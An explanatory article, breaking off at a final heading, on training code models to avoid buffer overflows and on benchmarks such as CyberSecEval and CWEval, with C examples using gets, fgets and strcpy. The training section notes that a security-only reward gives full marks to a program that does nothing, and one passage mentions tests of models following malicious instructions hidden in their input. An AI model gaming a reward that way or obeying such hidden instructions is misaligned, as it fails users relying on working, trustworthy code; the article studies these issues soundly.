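# Training code models to avoid memory-safety vulnerabilities, and measuring the result

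## Buffer overflows and the training of code models

A code model is a language model that people use to write or complete code. When asked for C or C++, these models often produce programs that lack memory safety, meaning that the programs can read or write memory outside the area reserved for their data. The models learned from code written by human programmers, who had been making the same mistake for decades.

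Since 2021, researchers have tried to train code models not to write vulnerable code. Security alignment, as this is called, further trains an existing code model so that it writes secure code without being asked. A program can become safer by doing less, so an evaluation of any of these methods should also check whether a model that scores as more secure still writes programs that work.

### What C leaves to the programmer

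A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as the characters of a name. In C, the line `char name[16];` sets aside sixteen bytes, numbered 0 to 15. An English letter takes one byte, and C marks the end of text with an extra zero byte, the null terminator. This buffer therefore holds at most fifteen letters.

An out-of-bounds write puts data past the end of a buffer or before its start. Writing past the end is called a buffer overflow. The extra bytes overwrite adjacent memory, which may hold another variable or the address where the program resumes after the current function finishes. Overflows generally lead to crashes, according to MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and attackers can often use them to run their own code. An out-of-bounds read doesn't change memory but can disclose its contents, such as a password.

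C prevents neither error, because it passes an array to a function as an address without a length. The function cannot distinguish a 16-byte buffer from a 1,000-byte one unless the programmer supplies the size separately, and the language adds no check when the program runs. This keeps C fast and close to the hardware, but it leaves the programmer responsible for bounded buffer handling, which means checking or limiting the amount of data against the size of its destination. Java and Perl manage memory themselves and, as MITRE notes, are not subject to buffer overflows. Ada and C# typically guard against them, though a programmer can turn the protection off.

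### One program, written with gets and with fgets

Suppose a prompt asks for a C program that reads a name and prints a greeting. One version reads the name with the library function `gets`:

```c
char name[16];
gets(name);
printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
```

Another uses `fgets`, which takes the size of the buffer as well as its address:

```c
char name[16];
if (fgets(name, sizeof(name), stdin)) {
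    char *p = strchr(name, '\n');
    if (p) *p = '\0';
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

The C coding standard of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute describes both functions in its rule *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data*. `gets` copies characters until the end of the line, discards the newline and adds a null terminator. It cannot limit how much it copies, and the 2011 edition of the C standard removed it. `fgets` copies at most one character fewer than the size it receives, so at most fifteen here, and then adds the terminator.

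| Name typed | Bytes `gets` writes | Bytes `fgets` writes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 letters | 11 | 12, including the newline | Both programs greet correctly |
| 15 letters | 16 | 16 | Both programs greet correctly |
| 16 letters | 17 | 16 | `gets` writes one byte out of bounds; `fgets` loses one letter |
| 24 letters | 25 | 16 | `gets` writes nine bytes out of bounds; `fgets` loses nine letters |

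A functional test checks whether a program gives the required output on ordinary input. Both versions pass a test that enters "Alexandria", which has ten letters, and checks for "Hello, Alexandria". Only a security test, which runs the program on input built to trigger a particular weakness, can distinguish them. Here, that input can be any name of sixteen letters or more.

The two lines with `strchr` in the safer version remove the newline, which `fgets` keeps and `gets` discards. Without them, the greeting ends with a stray blank line, which a strict functional test would reject. A model that has only learned to replace `gets` with `fgets` can therefore fix the overflow but break the program. Cutting nine letters off a long name is also memory-safe but wrong, and the program's next read will pick up the letters that `fgets` left in the input. CMU SEI accepts truncation but prefers a destination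 large enough for the data, for example through `getline`, which enlarges its buffer to fit.

### The CWE catalogue

Studies of insecure code need a shared list of what counts as a flaw, and nearly all of them use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, numbered catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). A separate system, CVE, records individual flaws in specific products.

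MITRE compiles its yearly list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), from CVE records. Eight of its entries matter for memory safety in generated C code, and the table shows their ranks.

| Entry | Kind of mistake | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-119 | Any read or write outside the bounds of a buffer | Not listed |
| CWE-120 | Copying data into a buffer without checking that it fits | 11 |
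| CWE-121 | Overflow of a buffer on the stack, where a function keeps its local variables | 14 |
| CWE-125 | Out-of-bounds read | 8 |
| CWE-190 | Integer overflow: a number exceeds the largest value its type can hold and wraps round | Not listed |
| CWE-416 | Use after free: a program goes on using memory it has already given back | 7 |
| CWE-476 | Use of a pointer that points to nothing (a null pointer) | 13 |
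| CWE-787 | Out-of-bounds write | 5 |

CWE-190, integer overflow, is an arithmetic error that often leads to a memory error. If a length calculation wraps round to a small number, the program reserves a buffer that is too small for the data it then copies in.

The entries overlap because the catalogue has levels. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) describes four, which are, from most abstract to most specific, "pillar", "class", "base" and "variant". CWE-119 is a class, and CWE-787, CWE-125 and CWE-120 fall under it. MITRE discourages analysts from labelling real vulnerabilities with a number that broad, and CWE-119 dropped out of the 2025 list. The `gets` program above fits CWE-119, 120, 121 and 787. The same bug can therefore have different numbers in two benchmarks, and comparing their results entry by entry may be less informative than it seems.

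### Reading the code and running it

One of two ways to look for these weaknesses in model-written code is to use a static analyser, which searches the source code without running it. The best-known in this literature is GitHub's CodeQL. One of its rules, documented in *Use of dangerous function*, reports every call to `gets` and recommends `fgets` instead, because `gets` has no safe use with unknown input. The Internet Worm of 1988 spread partly by exploiting `gets`.

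Most overflows can't be identified from a function's name alone. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, used CodeQL to check code from a commercial model and found that CodeQL had limited ability to work out array lengths. An analyser can also report an overflow that will never happen. In one scenario, the model's code printed three random numbers into 32-byte buffers. CodeQL reported an out-of-bounds write because a number of that type can take up to 47 characters, plus the terminator. But the numbers came from C's `rand` function, which returns at most 2,147,483,647 on an ordinary Linux system. With six decimals, that number takes 17 characters and fits in the buffer, so a test that ran the program would have found nothing wrong.

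Running the program can also miss flaws. A test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. An overflow of a byte or two may also land in unused memory, so that the program prints the right answer and exits normally. But running a program allows both its function and its security to be checked. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, did this for a hundred Python tasks. They counted a program as secure only if it passed every functional test and no exploit test succeeded. They also tried automated repair of vulnerable programs, which removed few of the flaws and often broke functions that had worked.

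The joint pass rate is the share of programs that pass both functional and security tests. The functionality-security gap is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate, which is the share of programs that work but fail the security tests. A hypothetical example shows why it helps to have all of these figures. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 work, 55 pass the security tests and 50 do both. After security training, 60 work, 85 pass the security tests and 50 do both. The security pass rate has risen from 55% to 85% and the gap has narrowed from 30 points to 10, but the number of programs that both work and pass the security tests is still 50.

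### The Copilot study of 2021

In June 2021, GitHub released Copilot, an autocomplete tool for programmers built on OpenAI's Codex models. Researchers had already measured how often such models wrote working code, but Pearce and colleagues were the first to systematically examine the security of that code, in August 2021. Their result prompted the research on secure code generation.

"Asleep at the Keyboard?" tested Copilot on 89 scenarios, each an incomplete program that a naive but working completion could make vulnerable. The researchers requested up to 25 completions per scenario and got 1,689 valid programs. They used CodeQL to check most of the C and Python programs and checked the rest by hand. About 40% of all the valid programs were vulnerable. The rate was higher in C (258 of 513, or 50%) than in Python (219 of 571, or 38%).

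The figure for C combines several kinds of mistake. In the scenarios for the buffer weaknesses CWE-119, CWE-125 and CWE-787, the study's counts add up to 68 vulnerable programs out of 182, or 37%. The rate was much higher in the null-pointer scenarios, at 58 out of 66, or 88%, because Copilot's code routinely allocated memory and then used it without checking that the allocation had succeeded.

These numbers are not rates for everyday programming, because the researchers designed the scenarios to elicit the flaw. In other respects they probably undercounted, because they checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted and gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt. They also did not test whether the programs worked. If a prompt asked for code to delete a database record and Copilot wrote code to update one, the completion could still count as non-vulnerable. It is unknown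 how many of the roughly 1,000 programs counted as non-vulnerable did what the prompt asked.

One experiment in the study that bears directly on training used a Python task in which careless code lets an attacker alter a database query. With the plain prompt, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When a securely written database function was placed above the gap Copilot had to fill, 0 of 18 were vulnerable, and with an insecure function, 17 of 18 were. Adding the words "in a secure manner" to the comment gave 10 of 25. With samples this small, the difference between 6 and 10 means little, but the difference between 0 and 17 is unlikely to be chance. Copilot tended to match the code around it, and asking for secure code did not change that. But it could already write the secure query, which is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model to write secure code by default.

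The field grew quickly afterwards. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024) reviews studies of language models and code security. Its 2026 revision covers 102 studies, of which only four date from 2021 and 2022, and 41 from 2025. Among the 21 that report weaknesses in generated code, out-of-bounds writes and integer overflows each appear in six. The reviewers declined to compare vulnerability rates between studies because the tasks and set-ups differ too much. For the same reason, the 40% figure applies only to a preview version of one product in 2021. Another review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), cites tests in which newer versions still produced insecure code. Recent measurements are needed to show how recent models do on C.

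### Two aims that share the word "safety"

Developers who say they have made a code model "safe" may mean that it refuses to help attackers, for example by declining to write malware, or that it writes secure code for honest users. These two properties are largely independent. A model that refuses every request for malware can still use `gets` when answering a student's homework question, and a model that handles buffers flawlessly may help anyone who asks, including attackers.

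Models learn to refuse from hostile requests paired with refusals. Security alignment instead uses ordinary requests paired with secure programs, since it concerns honest users who ask for something like a greeting program and don't mention buffers. Some benchmarks, including CyberSecEval, test both refusal and secure coding and score them separately.

### How further training changes a model

A code model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) in a vast body of public code. Pearce and colleagues stress that the resulting model produces the most likely continuation, which may not be the best one. Later training has made models much better at writing code that works. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that scores on *HumanEval*, a standard set of small programming problems, have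 risen from single digits to over 95%. But *HumanEval* checks whether code works, so the higher scores are almost no evidence that models avoid buffer overflows.

**Supervised fine-tuning** continues next-token prediction on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For security, each example might pair a prompt with a function that a programmer has repaired. Training raises the probability of every token in the repaired function. The data includes only code the model should write, so the probability of the unsafe `gets` version falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

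A **preference pair** supplies the missing half. It consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better: here, the program with `fgets` and the program with `gets`. **Preference optimisation** trains on such pairs. Give the better answer a score *a* and the worse answer a score *b*, and turn the difference into a probability that the better one wins:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give P = 0.5, and training pushes P towards 1. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), an answer's score is β × log(new probability ÷ old probability). The model being trained assigns the new probability, and a frozen copy made before training assigns the old one. The constant β controls how closely the model keeps to its old behaviour. SimPO, a related method, does not use a frozen copy. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and sets a minimum margin between the two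 answers' scores.

The DPO formula depends only on the difference between the two programs' scores. With β set to 1 and natural logarithms, both scores are 0 and P is 0.5 before training. If training doubles the probability of the `fgets` program and halves that of the `gets` program, the scores become 0.69 and −0.69, and P rises to 0.8. If training instead halves the probability of the `fgets` program and reduces that of the `gets` program to an eighth of its original value, the scores become −0.69 and −2.08. The difference is the same, so P is again 0.8, but the model has become less likely to write either program. The lost probability has gone to answers that appear in no pair and may not compile. In this way, a model can move away from insecure code without moving towards working code.

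A **reward model** is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers can train it on the same pairs with the same formula, where *a* and *b* are now the numbers it returns. It can then score programs that nobody has labelled. In **reinforcement learning**, the code model writes several programs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring programs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the code model learns from its own attempts, including mistakes that no fixed collection of examples would contain. A static analyser or tests can also provide the scores in place of a reward model.

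This kind of training does not preserve behaviour that the reward leaves out. If the reward only subtracts points for flaws that an analyser finds, a program that reads no name and prints nothing gets full marks. Adding functional test results to the reward fixes this particular problem, provided that every prompt in the training set has a test.

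## CyberSecEval: matching generated code against insecure patterns

CyberSecEval, a benchmark that Meta released in December 2023, includes a secure-coding test that searches a model's answer for patterns that often lead to vulnerabilities. The answer passes if none of them appears. Because the test does not run the code, a program that reads no input and prints nothing could pass.

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether seven models would help with cyberattacks, and they complied with about half of the requests.

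### From a flagged line to a test

The Insecure Code Detector both finds the material for the tests and grades the models' answers. This static analyser has 189 rules covering 50 CWE entries in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. Some rules are regular expressions. Others use weggli, a search language for C and C++, or Semgrep, a similar tool that handles more languages. The detector also works on fragments that do not compile, which is useful because a model's answer may stop in the middle of a function.

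To make the tests, Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector over a large collection of open-source code. For example, it might flag a C file that calls `strcpy`, which copies text without checking the size of the destination. An autocomplete test gives the model the ten lines before that call and asks for the code that comes next. For an instruct test, a language model reads the flagged line and the code around it, then writes a request for something similar, such as C code that parses a CSV file. In both cases, the detector scans the tested model's answer to check whether it repeats the original programmer's mistake.

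This procedure is easy to extend, and its tasks come from real projects, unlike the scenarios that Pearce and colleagues designed for Copilot. But if no rule covers a weakness, the benchmark neither tests for it nor detects it in generated code. The original files may also have been in models' pretraining data. Bhatt and colleagues recorded the source repository of each of these tests so that developers can exclude it from training.

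The benchmark reports three pass rates. Let Nₐ be the number of autocomplete prompts and pₐ the number of answers to them in which the detector finds nothing. Let Nᵢ and pᵢ be the same counts for instruct prompts. Then:

autocomplete pass rate = pₐ ÷ Nₐ

instruct pass rate = pᵢ ÷ Nᵢ

overall pass rate = (pₐ + pᵢ) ÷ (Nₐ + Nᵢ)

If a model passes 120 of 200 autocomplete tests and 240 of 300 instruct tests, its pass rates are 60% for autocomplete, 80% for instruct and 72% overall. The overall rate gives more weight to the larger test set, so here it is higher than 70%, the simple average of the other two. None of the formulas measures whether the code works.

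### What a rule for C matches

Bhatt and colleagues designed the detector to find insecure coding practices, meaning risky habits, rather than specific vulnerabilities. Public rules written in the same notations give examples for C, although Meta's own rules may differ in detail. Semgrep's rule *insecure-use-string-copy-fn* matches every call to `strcpy` or to `strncpy`, a version that takes a character limit. In *weggli patterns*, a security researcher who publishes as 0xdea offers searches for unbounded copying that match `gets`, `strcpy` and several related functions by name. These searches would flag the greeting program that uses `gets` but not the version that uses `fgets`.

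Matching by name produces both false alarms and missed flaws. Meta (2025), announcing a later benchmark for code repair, illustrates a buffer overflow with a function that uses `strcpy` to copy its input into an eight-byte buffer. Meta suggests either checking the length before copying or using `strncpy` and adding the null terminator by hand. The table shows the results of applying the two public rules to the flawed code, both fixes, and a hand-written loop that makes the same mistake without calling `strcpy`.

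| Code that fills `char buffer[8]` | Can it overflow? | Semgrep rule | weggli search |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy(buffer, input);` | Yes | Match | Match |
| `if (strlen(input) < sizeof(buffer)) { strcpy(buffer, input); }` | No | Match | Match |
| `strncpy(buffer, input, sizeof(buffer) - 1);` and then `buffer[sizeof(buffer) - 1] = '\0';` | No | Match | No match |
| `while ((buffer[i] = input[i]) != '\0') i++;` with `i` starting at 0 | Yes | No match | No match |

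The Semgrep rule flags both of Meta's fixes. The reason given for flagging `strncpy` is that it does not always add a terminator, but the rule does not check whether the next line adds one. Neither rule matches the loop, which overflows on the same inputs as `strcpy`.

A more precise pattern in 0xdea's collection matches calls to `strncat`, which appends text to a buffer, that pass the full size of something as the limit. This is a common mistake, because the limit should be the space still free. But even this pattern matches only the form of the call, without calculating how much data will arrive or how much space is left.

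### Correcting for the detector's errors

Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model answers per language by hand and compared their labels with the detector's results. Across all eight languages, 96% of the answers the detector flagged were insecure (its precision), and it flagged 79% of all the insecure answers (its recall).

Those figures allow a rough correction:

insecure answers = flagged answers × precision ÷ recall

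If the detector flags 30 of 100 answers with 96% precision, 28.8 of the flagged answers are insecure. If those are 79% of all the insecure answers, the total is 28.8 ÷ 0.79, or about 36. A pass rate of 70% therefore suggests that about 64% of the answers are secure.

The correction's accuracy depends on the error rates, which are uncertain for C alone. If a third of the 50 labelled C answers were insecure, the recall for C is estimated from about 17 programs, and one more missed flaw would lower it by six percentage points.

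Security training creates a bigger problem, because it changes the mix of a model's mistakes. Suppose, ignoring false alarms, that a model writes 36 insecure programs out of 100, and 28 of them match a rule. Training then removes the matching pattern from 20 of those 28. Ten of the 20 now limit the copy properly, but the other ten replace `strcpy` with an unbounded loop.

| | Before training | After training |
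|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs that match a rule | 28 | 8 |
| Insecure programs that match no rule | 8 | 18 |
| All insecure programs | 36 | 26 |
| Recall | 78% | 31% |
| Estimate using the old recall | 36 | 10 |

The number of flagged programs falls by 71%, but the number of insecure programs falls by only 28%, and the old correction no longer helps. The risk of overstating the improvement is greatest when the same detector guides the training and measures the result. ProSec, which trains code models on preference pairs, uses CyberSecEval's detector to choose the pairs. The detector can also understate improvement. A model that learns to check the length before calling `strcpy` has improved, but a rule that matches the function's name still flags its code.

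Recall can be far below 79% even without any training. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) gave GitHub Copilot 130 Python prompts, each aimed at one of 75 CWE entries. They read every answer and found the targeted weakness in 96 of them (73.84%). CodeQL reported it in 24 (18.46%), and Bandit, a Python analyser, in 14 (10.77%). CodeQL's recall was therefore at most 25%, although 36 of the prompts came from examples in its own documentation.

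CodeQL is a different tool from Meta's detector, and the dataset leaves out memory buffer errors, so the 25% doesn't apply to C. But sample selection probably explains part of the difference. CyberSecEval's prompts start from lines that its rules already match, which favours flaws the detector can find. Siddiq and Santos started from catalogues of weaknesses and wrote 45 of the examples themselves.

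Siddiq and Santos also tested an open model, InCoder, and found 88 vulnerable answers by hand, 20 with CodeQL and 12 with Bandit. Copilot did slightly worse by all three methods. An analyser that misses most flaws can still rank two models correctly if it misses a similar share for each, and Siddiq and Santos suggest using analysers for quick comparisons between models. The shares are less likely to be similar when one model is compared before and after security training.

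### The first results, and a doubtful measure of quality

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the detector flagged about 30% of their answers as insecure. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, which they described as the most capable at coding of the models tested, passed 75% of the tests. Those models are now obsolete, but the study attracted attention for finding that models better at coding tended to write insecure code more often. The pattern held for both kinds of prompt and within individual languages. The researchers speculated that models which learn more from their training data also learn more of its insecure coding practices.

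That finding depends on how CyberSecEval measures coding ability. A model could score well on security by writing unusable code, so CyberSecEval also measures quality, but without running the code. It uses BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share, to compare each answer with the original open-source code. That original contains the line the detector flagged. A model that reproduces it word for word gets the highest possible quality score but fails the security test, while one that replaces `strcpy` with a bounded copy loses a little similarity and passes. Some of the apparent conflict between quality and security therefore comes from the way quality is measured.

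BLEU is also a poor guide to whether a program works. Changing `<` to `<=` in the length check in the table above leaves the text almost identical, but an eight-letter input then passes the check, and its nine bytes, including the terminator, overflow the buffer by one. A correct program that uses different variable names and a different library function would score much lower.

*LLMSecCode* (Rydén, Schiller and colleagues, 2024) measured coding ability with tests that run the code, so its comparison avoids the problem with BLEU. Of nine models, DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct was the best at writing and repairing programs. But Llama 2 7B Chat, a small general-purpose chat model, did best on the secure-coding tests, which included CyberSecEval's instruct prompts. No vulnerability was found in 76.5% of its responses. This fits the pattern Bhatt and colleagues reported but does not confirm their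 explanation, since a weak model may write too little usable code to contain a flaw.

Rydén and colleagues also found that rewording the prompts could change results by 9%, and changing settings such as the randomness of the model's output could change them by 10%. A gain of a few points after training therefore means little unless both versions of the model were tested with the same prompts and settings.

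*SECODEPLT* (2024), which introduces a competing benchmark, reports that a language model judged only 67.81% of CyberSecEval's Python prompts to be relevant to security. For CWE-338, the use of predictable random numbers where security requires unpredictable ones, it judged only 4 of 30 relevant. The paper attributes the irrelevant prompts to false alarms in the detector and to cutting code out of its context, which can make harmless code look dangerous.

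Irrelevant prompts can distort the score in either direction. If a prompt asks for a program that shuffles quiz questions, predictable random numbers are fine, and flagging them would be a false alarm. Other prompts may give models no opportunity to make the mistake, so every model passes. The 67.81% figure is best read as an estimate because it comes from an automated judge and from researchers promoting an alternative, but it is still large enough to matter when the differences between models are small.

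### Use in 2026

Researchers were still using the insecure-code test in October 2026. *Improving Secure Code Generation with Category-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (Abazar, De Carli and Tan, 2026) uses it as the main benchmark for a method that adds short security advice and sample code to the prompt without changing the model. The evaluation used 1,066 CyberSecEval tasks, including 227 in C. Without the advice, the three small open models tested passed 53% to 60% of the C tasks and 71% to 75% of the C++ tasks.

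Because CyberSecEval has no functional tests, Abazar and colleagues reported CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares code structure and data flow. In C, the scores were around 20 out of 100 with and without the advice. Answers so unlike the reference could be good programs written differently or programs that do not work, and the score does not show which.

They therefore also used CodeGuard+, a benchmark of Python, C and C++ tasks that combines functional tests with CodeQL. Its joint pass rate uses CodeQL's results instead of security tests. The table shows each result without and with the added advice, rounded to whole percentages.

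| Model | CyberSecEval pass rate, C only | CodeGuard+ security rate | CodeGuard+ functional pass rate | CodeGuard+ joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56 → 67 | 63 → 64 | 98 → 94 | 62 → 59 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 53 → 69 | 64 → 64 | 65 → 67 | 35 → 45 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 60 → 78 | 55 → 71 | 63 → 74 | 35 → 46 |

On CyberSecEval, the advice improved all three models' scores by 11 to 17 points. On CodeGuard+, Qwen2.5-Coder's security rate rose slightly, but its joint pass rate, the share of programs that both work and are secure, fell. The drop was only three programs out of 103 tasks, so it may be noise. DeepSeek-Coder's security rate did not change, but its joint pass rate rose by ten points. The security rate alone would not have shown either change in the joint pass rate.

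### What later versions added

Later versions of CyberSecEval have mostly added tests of things other than insecure code generation. Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2* describes new tests of whether attackers can abuse a model that runs code, whether the model can carry out attacks itself, and whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in its input. Version 2 also counts how often models refuse harmless requests. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reports measurements that Meta made while developing its Llama 3 models. The current version, CyberSecEval 4, also covers persuasive scam emails and autonomous attacks. Meta's documentation still lists the autocomplete and instruct tests.

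The insecure-code test still relies on scanning. According to *CyberSecEval 3*, a guide from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, version 3 scores answers with Code Shield, a tool that Meta released alongside Llama 3. Meta also offers it as a filter for code that models write in live products. Meta's *CodeShield* describes a quick scan that takes under 100 milliseconds and resolves about 90% of cases, followed by a slower scan for the rest. Pattern matching suits this use because a quick warning helps even if the scan misses some flaws. But if a developer filters a model's answers with Code Shield and then scores them with the same rules, the pass rate will be close to 100% regardless of how many flaws the filter missed.

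Version 4 added two sets of tests for defensive skills. One, which Meta's *Llama Protections* calls CyberSOCEval, covers the work of teams that monitor networks for attacks. The other, AutoPatchBench, is more relevant to memory safety, and it does run programs. It contains 136 flaws found in real C and C++ projects by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until one makes it crash. The model has to repair existing code, so AutoPatchBench does not measure how often a model introduces overflows when writing new code.

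A repair must compile, survive the input that caused the original crash, and then survive ten more minutes of fuzzing. Finally, a script runs the repaired program and the project developers' fixed version on many inputs and compares their internal values. This comparison matters because a patch can stop a crash by breaking the feature that crashed.

In April 2025, Meta tested several models on 113 of the simpler flaws. The models produced patches that compiled and stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but only 5% to 11% passed every check. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate dropped from 61.1% (69 flaws) to 5.3% (6 flaws) with every check applied. Those models are old, and Meta used a basic program to generate the patches, so the rates don't indicate what current models can do. The size of the drop still shows that stopping a crash is weak evidence that a patch fixes the flaw.

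Meta also asked security experts to review 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the extra fuzzing. The experts accepted 5 and rejected 39. The script that compares each patch with a correct version passed all 5 good patches and rejected 32 of the bad ones, so 7 of the 12 patches that passed both fuzzing and the comparison were wrong.

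## CWEval: running generated programs on hostile input

In January 2025, Peng, Cui and colleagues at Columbia University released *CWEval*, a benchmark that runs every generated program on both ordinary and hostile input. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWE entries in five languages. Of these tasks, 25 are in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go. The remaining 11 are C tasks devoted to memory vulnerabilities.

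### What a task contains

The model receives part of a source file, with a function's signature, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. It has to write the function's body. Every task involves a risky operation, such as unpacking an archive or logging a user's message, but the standard prompt does not mention security. CWEval therefore measures how a model writes code by default, which security alignment tries to change.

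Each task comes with a functional test suite, a security test suite and two reference solutions. One solution works but contains the weakness, so it passes only the functional tests, which confirms that the security tests catch a mistake the functional tests miss. The other passes both suites, which confirms that a program can satisfy both.

In a hypothetical buffer-overflow task based on the greeting program, with its 16-byte buffer, the functional test enters "Alexandria" and checks that the output exactly matches the expected text. The security test enters 200 letters and checks that the program writes nothing out of bounds.

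| Generated program | Functional test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the name with `gets` | Pass | Fail |
| Reads it with `fgets` and removes the newline | Pass | Pass |
| Reads it with `fgets` but keeps the newline | Fail | Pass |
| Reads nothing and prints nothing | Fail | Pass |

Only the second program counts towards the joint pass rate. The hostile name is long because a one-byte overflow may go unnoticed, whereas 200 letters would almost certainly crash the `gets` program. Test writers can also compile C code with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks that catch most out-of-bounds accesses and stop the program.

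One CWEval task involves a buffer but tests for log injection (CWE-117) rather than a memory-safety weakness. The function has to format a user's message as a log entry and place it in a buffer. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) trace a model's attempt. The model used `snprintf`, which takes a limit on how much it may write, and the code handled an ordinary message correctly. But it kept any line breaks in the message, so an attacker could send a line break followed by a forged log entry. A repaired version still limited the copy but also replaced line breaks and tabs with spaces.

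A model trained only to handle buffers safely could still fail that task. The 20 general C tasks share no CWE entries with the 11 memory tasks, so scores on the general tasks are a poor guide to memory safety. The overall score isn't much better, since the memory tasks make up 9% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every memory error and changed nothing else could gain at most nine points.

### Four measures of the same programs

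A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers collect several programs for each task. Let n be the number of programs, p the number that pass the functional tests, and b the number that pass both the functional and the security tests. CWEval reports two rates for k attempts:

func@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − p, k) ÷ C(n, k)

func-sec@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − b, k) ÷ C(n, k)

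C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen programs fail, so func@k estimates the probability that at least one works. Likewise, func-sec@k estimates the probability that at least one both works and passes the security tests. When k = 1, the formulas reduce to p ÷ n and b ÷ n, and func-sec@1 is the joint pass rate.

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, introduced the functionality-security gap, which they define for any number of attempts, and the conditional vulnerability rate:

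functionality-security gap = func@k − func-sec@k

conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) ÷ p

The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security tests. For a group of tasks, such as all the C tasks, p and b are totals over the group.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task. Eight work, and five of those eight also pass the security tests. Then func@1 is 0.8, func-sec@1 is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3. The conditional vulnerability rate is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. Allowing more attempts changes the first three figures, even though the ten programs stay the same:

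| Attempts (k) | func@k | func-sec@k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 0.778 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

With five attempts, the gap almost disappears. But a programmer who gets five programs still has to work out which ones are secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) tests 32 models on CWEval and treats one attempt (k = 1) as the everyday case, in which a developer accepts the first answer. It uses k = 50 to estimate whether a model can produce a secure solution at all.

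The gap and the conditional vulnerability rate can also move in opposite directions. Suppose training damages the model in the example, so that only four of its ten programs work and two of those are secure. The gap narrows from 0.3 to 0.2, even though the conditional vulnerability rate rises from 0.375 to 0.5 and func-sec@1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

### Results on CWEval

The first CWEval results cover models that are now obsolete, but Santos de Moura and colleagues use them as a starting point for their own comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code in 69% of attempts, but only about 38% of its programs passed both the functional and the security tests, a gap of about 31 points. GPT-4o's gap was about 30 points.

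In October 2026, Al Mamun and Uddin reported results for four open-weight models with 14 to 30 billion parameters: Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder. They collected five programs per task and gave the models no security advice. Of the programs that worked, 29.2% failed the security tests, with rates for individual models between 28% and 31%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a proprietary model, wrote working code in 84.7% of attempts and code that also passed the security tests in 81.2%, so only about 4% of its working programs failed the security tests. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to fairly small open models and not to current models in general.

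Al Mamun and Uddin then tried several ways of getting the models to write secure code without retraining them. Retrieval adds a general security instruction and five possibly relevant CWE descriptions to the prompt. CodeGuarder adds explanations of past vulnerabilities, with examples of flawed and repaired code. The researchers' own method, SecGent, selects CWE descriptions more carefully, generates its own tests and uses the results to repair the program. The table gives averages for the four open-weight models with one attempt per task, rounded to whole percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the published pass rates.

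| Method | Functional pass rate | Security pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security advice | 73 | 54 | 52 | 21 | 29 |
| CodeGuarder | 60 | 60 | 52 | 8 | 14 |
| Retrieval | 70 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 11 |
| SecGent | 80 | 77 | 72 | 8 | 10 |

All three methods cut the gap from 21 points to 8. CodeGuarder also halved the conditional vulnerability rate and raised the security pass rate, but it left the joint pass rate at 52% because the models wrote fewer working programs. SecGent's joint pass rate was 20 points higher than CodeGuarder's.

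A JavaScript task shows how security advice can break a program. The function has to store user-supplied values for the header of a web request or response, and a line break in a value could let an attacker add header lines. With retrieval, four of Qwen3-Coder's five programs failed the functional tests because they accepted a language setting only if it named a single language. That check kept out line breaks, but it also rejected `en-US, en; q=0.9`, a valid list of preferred languages.

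The trade-off is milder for stronger systems. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code, a coding agent that can run and check its own work, with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the tasks. Prompting for secure and functional code, instead of stressing only function, raised the security pass rate from 87% to 91% but lowered the functional pass rate from 94% to 89%. The joint pass rate rose by only about one point.

These methods leave the model itself unchanged. Researchers have also used CWEval to test models after security training, including SecCoderX, which learns from a reward model.

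### How far to trust a score

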